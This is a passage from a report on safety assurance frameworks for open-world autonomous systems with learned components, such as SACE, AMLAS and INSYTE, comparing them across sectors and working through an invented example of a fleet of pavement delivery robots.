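The three uses of AI remain, but the last now includes verification as well as design and development, which would cover a language model that proposes edge cases for tests. According to ISO/IEC, the guidance applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, goes into detail on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. Experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing it together, which should help with disputes over words like "algorithm". Until they finish, nobody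 can tell whether the requirements will be firm enough to settle a disagreement between a developer and an assessor.

### SACE: from the operating context to the safety case

The University of York's SACE is the most complete process of the group. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages, which engineers repeat as the design develops, and each stage produces part of a safety case. Safety cases are a sensible format for a cross-sector method because they are already familiar in other sectors. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives examples from aeronautics and defence, including a NASA report that describes such cases as the most suitable basis for certifying increasingly autonomous systems.

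| Stage | Main input | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The concept for the machine | Its surroundings, autonomous tasks and scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The operating context | Decisions that could lead to harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Hazardous scenarios and a definition of "sufficiently safe" | Safety requirements for the whole machine |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above | Requirements for each part |
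| 5. Design | Requirements for each part | A justified design |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The design | Ways it could fail, with countermeasures |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Conditions beyond the intended ones | A strategy for limiting risk there |
| 8. Verification | Requirements and context | Test results and proofs |

The first stage generalises the operational design domain (ODD) used for cars. For a robot that delivers small packages in an office, the engineers might list walls and doors. But lidar can fail to detect a translucent door, so they must also specify materials. As with an ODD, they can't include every detail, and *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* says that a complete definition for an open world "could be an intractable task".

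In the second stage, engineers break each scenario into steps and find the points where the machine has to decide something. They then compare what is really there with what the machine believes. For the office robot, part of the analysis looks like this:

| Object in the way? | Does the robot know? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep going at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Keep going more slowly | Less severe collision |
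| Yes | Yes | Go around it | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Keep going at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Keep going at the same speed | Safe |

The first and fifth rows describe the same hazardous scenario, because SACE defines a scenario by the situation and the decision. The robot's mistaken belief is only a possible cause. This definition makes the method easy to transfer, since engineers can identify the hazard before they know whether the robot will use a neural network. The method also covers needless caution, such as a car stopping at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there.

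In the third stage, engineers turn these scenarios into rules for the whole machine and tighter limits for when something fails. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, an autonomous insulin pump that loses its connection to the patient's electronic records might have to keep its current rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. But their list of hazardous scenarios includes a pump that keeps its rate while the patient's blood sugar rises. The fallback is therefore safe only if somebody notices in time, and the engineers would have to show that this is realistic on a busy ward.

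In stages 4 to 6, engineers apply the rules to the design and look for new ways it could fail. They go through prompts such as "part of" (the robot detects only part of an object) and "intermittent". The prompt "erroneous but credible" is especially useful for learned components, which can be wrong without any sign of trouble. If the analysis shows that the office robot may miss translucent walls, the team can add a different type of sensor.

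### Leaving the intended conditions

Stage 7 is SACE's most distinctive contribution. It requires engineers to show that a machine detects when it is leaving its intended conditions, makes the transition safely, and limits the risk once outside them. Detecting the change can be difficult. For example, a farm robot may be designed for rain but not for snow, and rain can turn to sleet and then to snow without a clear dividing line.

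Machines often have to use a simplified boundary. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but treats a wind speed of 12 km/h as its limit. The margin allows for a measurement error of 3 km/h. It protects the drone from gusts only if winds below 12 km/h never gust above 20 km/h, which engineers would have to check separately. They must also prevent the drone from switching rapidly between "inside" and "outside" when the wind is close to the limit.

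The right response depends on the machine. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car can't change the weather. Handing control to a person can be slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. At 30 metres per second, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

This stage helps only with conditions that are outside the stated domain and that engineers can imagine. It does not cover a poster showing a stop sign, for example, because the poster is inside the domain of a car meant for city streets. SACE acknowledges that such overlooked scenarios will exist, and its guidance is to keep them as few as possible and to design for robustness. In practice, designing for robustness mostly means using redundant parts of different kinds, and it is hard to prove that those parts are independent.

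### A German rule for autonomous systems

The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 covers the development and trustworthiness of autonomous and cognitive systems. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* points to it for autonomous systems covered by the EU's Machinery Directive, the predecessor of the Machinery Regulation. The rule could therefore be useful to makers of factory robots while they wait for harmonised standards on AI, although it wouldn't give them the legal presumption of conformity that those standards would.

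### How the main frameworks compare

| | Club objectives | TR 5469 | SACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open environment | Asks whether training data represents conditions of use | Discusses complex and changing environments | Covers the context and operation outside it |
| Data | One of the six angles | Discusses data coverage for identified risks | Leaves training data to AMLAS |
| Numerical targets | Leaves thresholds to developers | Discusses how to derive acceptance criteria | Takes "sufficiently safe" as given |
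| Change after release | One of the six angles | Discusses drift, monitoring and incidents | Covers only work before deployment |
| Use in two sectors | First version untried in practice | Worked examples for a car and a robot | Case studies in nuclear robotics and defence |

SACE covers the operating environment best, but its guidance ends when the machine enters service, which is when most unexpected situations arise in an open world. The club's objectives and TR 5469 extend beyond that point, but neither gives developers a comparable sequence of steps.

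None of the three frameworks defines how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues show why this is difficult with a British consultation on driverless cars, which offered the public three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and something safer than the average driver. None of the standards won a majority. The UN rules have since adopted the first one, but an insulin pump or an office robot would need a different comparison. York has a companion method for arguing that a system is socially and ethically acceptable, and McDermid and colleagues expect it to influence the definition of "acceptably safe". They admit that York's approach doesn't specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs.

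SACE has the best record of use outside its own examples, though that record is still small. Mulvana (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, develops a safety case for a robotic glovebox that processes nuclear material so that workers can stay out of dangerous areas. The robotic system is on trial for decommissioning work, but the AI that would direct it towards goals is hypothetical. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, describe a defence project that combined SACE with model-based safety assurance for a vehicle built as an engineering demonstrator. The two cases show that engineers outside the car industry can use the method, but neither provides a service record against which to check its predictions.

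## What a generalised framework would have to add

AMLAS, SACE and the draft TS 22440 each help with part of the work on an open-world learned system in any sector. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines what is still missing before engineers can trust such a system as much as a conventional one. It analyses why safety arguments for these systems remain uncertain and proposes extensions to conventional safety methods. It claims only that these extensions, combined in one framework, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

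The table sorts the gaps in existing frameworks by the 4+1 principles. For each principle, it lists a gap and an addition that would help to close it. The last principle has two.

| Principle | Gap in an open world | Addition | Where it exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements address the hazards | Nobody can list every hazardous situation | A testable model of the environment | Partly in cars, which have a standard way to list operating conditions but not their effects |
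| 2. Detailed requirements keep the intent | The risk target for the machine has no firm link to the targets for its parts | Traceable risk targets | In individual companies such as BMW; the car standards leave the method vague |
| 3. The software meets its requirements | Labels may be wrong, and test data may not match the conditions of use | Rules for weighing doubtful evidence | Nowhere, although researchers have methods |
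| 4. Developers control other dangerous behaviour | The machine meets things its developers never considered | Planned responses to novelty | Partly in cars, which must be able to stop at minimal risk |
| +1. Confidence matches the risk | Retraining can invalidate earlier evidence | Evidence that survives updates | In medical devices, for changes planned in advance |
| +1. Confidence matches the risk | A bought-in model comes without evidence for its use in the machine | Duties on suppliers of general models | Nowhere for use in a particular machine |

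### What the additions would involve

A list of operating conditions makes no predictions, so experience can show only that it is incomplete. A testable model would predict how often a machine will meet each condition and how often it will meet something that isn't on the list. A causal model would also predict their effects. If the model predicts 10 unlisted objects in 10,000 km and engineers find 30 in the recordings, they know it is wrong, perhaps before anyone gets hurt.

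The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and compare them before the machine moves at all. Suppose one team lists 80 hazardous conditions and another lists 60, with 40 in common. The second team found half of the first team's conditions, so it probably found about half of all conditions, which would make 120 in total. Together the lists contain 100 different conditions, so about 20 would still be missing. But this estimate is too low if both teams have the same blind spots, as engineers from the same industry may well have. Close agreement between teams is therefore weaker evidence of completeness than the Academies suggest.

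A generalised framework would have to show how each component's risk target follows from the harm it is meant to limit. Lab Manager quotes George Pappas, of the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates of 10⁻⁹. The contrast is fair, but the first figure usually counts wrong answers, while the second counts dangerous failures, which aviation measures per flight hour. Comparing them requires knowing how often a wrong answer leads to a dangerous failure.

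*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports on a 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where experts from several industries discussed this problem. The participants concluded that a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. They want engineers to attach measurements to requirements instead of components, and to have a systematic way of deriving component targets from system targets and checking that the component targets together satisfy them.

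Rules for doubtful evidence would matter most when a system's best estimate looks good. Suppose the limit is one serious injury in 10 million km, and two machines have the same best estimate of one in 20 million km:

| | Plausible range | Within the limit throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | One in 12 million to one in 35 million km | Yes |
| Machine B | One in 2 million to one in 200 million km | No |

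The Dagstuhl participants argued that developers should consider the width of this range as well as the expected level of safety, and collect more data if the range includes unacceptable outcomes. Under this approach, Machine B would have to wait for more data. A framework would also need to specify who decides how much to discount doubtful results.

A system can have a planned response to novelty without identifying the new thing. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, which may let the camera recognise the object, and leave a very large margin if the object looks capable of moving. The plan fails if the novelty detector misses the object. The Academies concede that such a detector depends on training data that varies in every important direction, and that nobody can check before deployment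 whether the data does. A framework would therefore also need a procedure for the cases the detector misses, including an independent investigation of incidents.

The Dagstuhl participants discussed safety cases that software re-evaluates whenever new test results or field data arrive, to keep evidence valid across updates. If a test failed, developers would see at once which claims had lost their support. The main obstacle is that companies structure their safety cases differently. Researchers also disagree about whether a safety case should be a model that computers evaluate or a document through which people communicate. A common framework could at least standardise the format.

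The duties on suppliers matter because a machine maker can't verify a general model alone. According to the National Academies, methods for proving properties of neural networks are orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and it isn't feasible to scale them up to give meaningful guarantees for large general models. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of such models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but doesn't require suppliers to test the models for use in a car or a robot. A stronger duty could require suppliers to report test results for each type of situation and to keep every version available unchanged, since an unannounced update would invalidate the machine maker's tests. Suppliers would probably resist sharing more about their data, since the industry treats training data as a competitive advantage, as the Dagstuhl participants observed.

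### INSYTE's eight dimensions

A framework for any sector also needs a way to decide how much work a particular machine requires. The usual "levels of autonomy" don't help much, because each industry defines its own. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Level 3 car relies on a human as its fallback, while a Level 3 ship in one maritime scheme does not.

INSYTE instead rates a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight characteristics and plots the ratings on a chart with one axis per characteristic. Porter and colleagues based it partly on 25 projects in fields from healthcare to quarrying. The table uses one reasonable reading of the definitions to rate a robot that delivers parcels along pavements and the battery estimator described earlier.

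| Dimension | What a high score means | Delivery robot | Battery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Developers gave goals or data instead of explicit rules | 2 | 3 |
| Adaptiveness | The system copes with many kinds of change | 2 | 1 |
| Breadth | It does many types of task | 2 | 0 |
| Depth | Its tasks have many complex steps | 3 | 0 |
| Environmental diversity | Its surroundings contain unlimited types of things and interactions | 5 | 2 |
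| Environmental dynamism | Its surroundings change often, fast and a lot | 4 | 2 |
| Independence from intervention | It works without human help | 2 | 5 |
| Independence from oversight | Nobody watches it while it works | 2 | 5 |

Sixteen people from healthcare, the car industry and other fields tested INSYTE on systems they knew, and 15 of them could see a use for it in their work. Some found it hard to choose between neighbouring levels. Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher one when in doubt, to avoid underestimating the risk.

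One tester from the car industry proposed using the result as a criticality grade, like the ASIL in ISO 26262, so that standards bodies could adjust their requirements to it. Porter and colleagues themselves suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate a "global risk score" from the result. Such a score would be attractive because the EU AI Act takes little account of how open a system's surroundings are.

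But a single score would be misleading. The robot's levels add up to 22 and the estimator's to 18, so the two systems would look similarly difficult, even though engineers tested the estimator against nearly every possible stuck bit and nobody could list everything a robot might meet on a pavement. More than half of the estimator's points come from working without people, which is normal for a component inside a battery system. A total also hides bad combinations, such as a rigid system in a fast-changing environment.

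Higher levels don't always mean more risk, either. The Dagstuhl participants thought risk was highest in the middle of the car industry's levels of automation, and complained that people had used those levels to influence policy on the assumption that risk rises with each one.

The more basic problem is that none of the eight dimensions measures harm. The delivery robot would get the same scores if it weighed 20 times as much. INSYTE therefore can't replace the sector as the basis for setting rigour unless engineers add a rating for severity. Severity could then determine how much evidence they need, and the INSYTE levels what kind. For example, a high score for environmental diversity would call for evidence about unlisted situations, and a high one for underspecification would call for checks on the training data.

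### A delivery robot and its rules

Suppose a company wants to run 500 of these delivery robots in a European city. Each weighs 40 kg loaded and travels at up to 6 km/h. The robots use cameras and a learned detector to avoid people, cross streets by themselves and can call a remote operator. Together, they cover 10,000 km a day. These figures and the ones that follow are invented.

The robot is probably machinery under EU law. It is too slow to count as a motor vehicle under the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers designs that can exceed 25 km/h. Its maker must therefore meet the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 and the AI requirements by August 2028. Local authorities decide whether the robot may use the pavement. Many US states have their own laws for delivery robots, with limits on weight and speed.

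ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 don't cover the robot because they are for road vehicles. ISO 13482 is for personal care robots, so it is a poor match for a machine that mostly passes strangers. The company could voluntarily use UL 4600, AMLAS or SACE. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also cites IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems in general. The company therefore has several methods to choose from, but no document sets out how safe a pavement robot must be.

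Much of the work on cars would still be useful:

| Step | What carries over from cars | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ratings for severity and exposure | Rating how well different pedestrians can avoid the robot |
| Domain | The hierarchy of scenery, weather and moving elements | Kerbs, steps, café tables, guide dogs |
| Requirements | Dividing a risk limit among components | The limit itself |
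| Data | Checks for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | Images taken from knee height |
| Testing | The formula for clean tests | The link between a bump and an injury |
| Monitoring | Detecting unfamiliar images | Where and when to stop |
| Change | Comparing versions on recorded trips | Approval for frequent updates |

### From hazards to data

The most obvious hazard is that the robot knocks somebody over. At full speed it has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 2,600 times as much. Most collisions would cause a bruise at worst, but an elderly person who falls could break a hip. The robot can also cause harm without touching anyone. If it stops on a narrow pavement, a wheelchair user may have to go into the road to get past it.

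ISO 26262's controllability rating is mostly about drivers. Here it has to cover people on foot, who differ a great deal in their ability to avoid a robot. Suppose a robot touches 1 in 10 of the pedestrians it fails to detect, because the rest step aside, and seriously injures 1 in 100 of those it touches. It then seriously injures 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians it fails to detect. For blind pedestrians, who can't see the robot coming, suppose the figure is 1 in 100. If 1 pedestrian in 200 is blind, including them raises the average risk by less than 5%, although each of them faces ten times the risk of a sighted pedestrian. The Dagstuhl participants warned that an average is probably not enough, since a new machine can shift risk from one group to another. The company would need a separate limit for blind pedestrians.

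No human benchmark exists for the overall limit, because nobody records how often couriers on foot bump into people. Suppose the city accepts one serious injury from such collisions in 10 million km. If the robot has to avoid 10 pedestrians per kilometre, it meets 100 million of them in that distance. One missed pedestrian in 1,000 is seriously injured, so the robot may miss 1,000 of them, or 1 in 100,000. (This leaves out the small increase from blind pedestrians.)

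The detector doesn't have to achieve this alone. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot stops within 1.2 metres. A simple short-range sensor can therefore stop it in time without identifying the obstacle. This is a big advantage over the stop-sign detector, which has to recognise a sign 80 metres away.

The team can now decide how to divide the work. The National Academies recommend plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves with more training data. Suppose the detector misses 4% of pedestrians after training on 10,000 images, and this miss rate halves each time the team quadruples the number of images.

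| Detector may miss | Training images needed | Short-range sensor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 160,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 million | 1 in 100 |

Both options meet the limit if the two devices fail independently. The first needs a hundredth as many images as the second, so the team would probably spend its money on a better sensor. But the team would have to look for things that both devices miss, such as a thin dog lead stretched across the pavement.

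Existing driving datasets would be of limited use for the detector, because most show the street from the height of a car. From knee height, a pedestrian a metre away appears mainly as a pair of legs. AMLAS's data checks would reveal this mismatch, and the team would have to collect new images.

### Testing, monitoring and updates

By the formula for clean tests, the fleet would have to drive 30 million km without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. That would take more than eight years. Bumps are more frequent than serious injuries, and if 1 in 100 causes a serious injury, the limit allows one bump per 100,000 km. The fleet could then show that it meets the limit by driving 300,000 km without a bump, which would take 30 days. This test depends on the figure of 1 in 100, which would have to come from medical records or experiments. It also misses any harm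 the robot causes by blocking the way.

The company could begin with an attendant walking beside each robot and remove the attendants once the robots have travelled far enough without a collision. The Dagstuhl participants had seen car companies use a similar approach and disagreed about whether it was responsible. Pedestrians haven't agreed to take part in the test. The National Academies want something like the review boards that approve research on human subjects, so that outsiders can examine the risks and protective measures before a trial starts. This would work well for the robot trial because a board can ask sensible questions without a finished standard.

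Stopping is usually safe on a wide pavement but not in the middle of a road. Suppose the robots drive for a combined 2,000 hours a day, spend 2% of that time crossing streets, and each have one false alarm an hour. If they stopped at every alarm, false alarms would stop a robot in the road about 40 times a day. The robot therefore needs a fallback that first gets it off the road, using sensors that don't depend on the learned detector. On the pavement it can slow down and look again, which is a much smaller problem for a delivery robot than for a car on a motorway.

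Software updates cause the same problem here as they do in cars. If the company releases a new version every week, each version covers only 70,000 km, less than a quarter of the distance needed for the bump test. The company would have to show that most of the old evidence still applies, or update less often. A change plan like those for medical devices could cover expected changes, such as a new district with cobbled streets.

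### The case for one framework

The robot example supports a common framework because most of the methods transfer even where the numbers don't. McDermid and colleagues argue that autonomous systems don't overturn established safety principles, such as the need to find any single failure that could cause an accident. The methods do need additions, many of which are the same in every sector. Without a shared framework, each industry has to work out separately how to check training data or compare two versions of a model.

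A generalised framework would most benefit sectors without their own rules. A company with 500 delivery robots can't afford to send experts to standards committees for ten years, as car makers can. It will either borrow from the car standards, without guidance on which parts apply, or do less safety work.

General models strengthen the case for a common framework. If one supplier sells the same model for cars, factory robots and hospital equipment, separate sector rules could require it to provide much the same information in several forms. Or none of the rules might require that information, because each regulator assumes another's rules cover the model. A weakness found in a factory may also matter in a hospital, and a common framework could require the supplier to warn both.

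### The case against

Harm, safe states and acceptable risk all depend on the machine and the people around it. Stopping can be a safe state for a robot on a pavement, but not for an aircraft in flight. The Dagstuhl participants noted that industries and cultures accept different levels of risk, and that people tolerated much more risk in the early days of steam railways than they would now. A framework with a single risk limit would be too strict for some machines and too lax for others.

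A generalised framework that sets no limits may become vague, like the club objectives that require "suitable" data. Measurements don't transfer easily either. The National Academies conclude that generalised performance metrics are generally not sufficient for evaluating safety, and call for research on metrics for specific tasks and operating scenarios. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians might be adequate for the delivery robot, with its short-range sensor, but not for a driverless truck.

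Regulators also differ in when they get involved. According to the National Academies, the US aviation authority usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety regulator more often does so near the end. A rule requiring developers to agree their risk targets with the regulator before starting design would fit the way aviation is regulated, but not road safety.

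It may also be too early to write a general standard. Engineers know how conventional hardware and software fail, and use that knowledge to decide what to test. The Dagstuhl participants concluded that nobody yet has a comparable theory for learned models. They would limit such models to functions where people can accept the consequences of failure, and learn from those applications. A standard written now could require methods that later turn out not to work.

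This is a good reason to keep detailed techniques out of a common framework, but not a reason to delay writing one. The delivery robot is the kind of application the participants had in mind, since it operates in an open world but can do relatively little damage. Companies will learn much more from such machines if they all record failures in the same way.

### A common core with sector rules

The obvious compromise is a common core that each sector supplements with its own rules. The National Academies favour this, finding that machine learning needs both cross-cutting and sector-specific standards, and that the two must fit together. The Dagstuhl participants also thought that distilling common principles would be ideal, but that good practice would be hard to share between industries.

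| Addition | Common core | Sector rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | How to state predictions and check them | Which conditions matter |
| Risk targets | How to divide a limit and show the reasoning | The limit, including limits for vulnerable groups |
| Doubtful evidence | How to report uncertainty | How much uncertainty is acceptable |
| Response to novelty | What to record and investigate | Safe states and how quickly to reach them |
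| Updates | How to compare versions | Which changes need approval |
| General models | What suppliers must disclose | Tests in the actual machine |

EASA is trying this within aviation. Its 2025 proposal sets out a generic framework, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to add rules for each area. In September 2026 Ryan reported that EASA was moving towards these area-specific rules. EASA also wants the framework to allow AI in further areas of aviation later, so that the agency doesn't have to start again each time.

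The first step shows that a regulator can write a core before settling every application. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026), EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", much as the Dagstuhl participants recommended. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the core's requirements as technology-independent, but they are less general than that suggests because the proposal leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI.

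Aviation is also an easy case because one agency writes both the core and the rules for each area, and the people who work in those areas already share ideas about catastrophic failure and levels of rigour. No one has that authority across sectors. The EU AI Act comes closest, but it sets no deadline for the Commission to adapt its common requirements to cars.

The general standard IEC 61508 is an older and more encouraging precedent. The car industry adapted it into ISO 26262, and industries without their own version can still use the original. A core for learned systems would likewise need default rules that apply until a sector replaces them. For the delivery robot, a default rule could require that, before removing the attendants, the company propose a limit on serious injuries, publish its reasoning and have an independent assessor review it.
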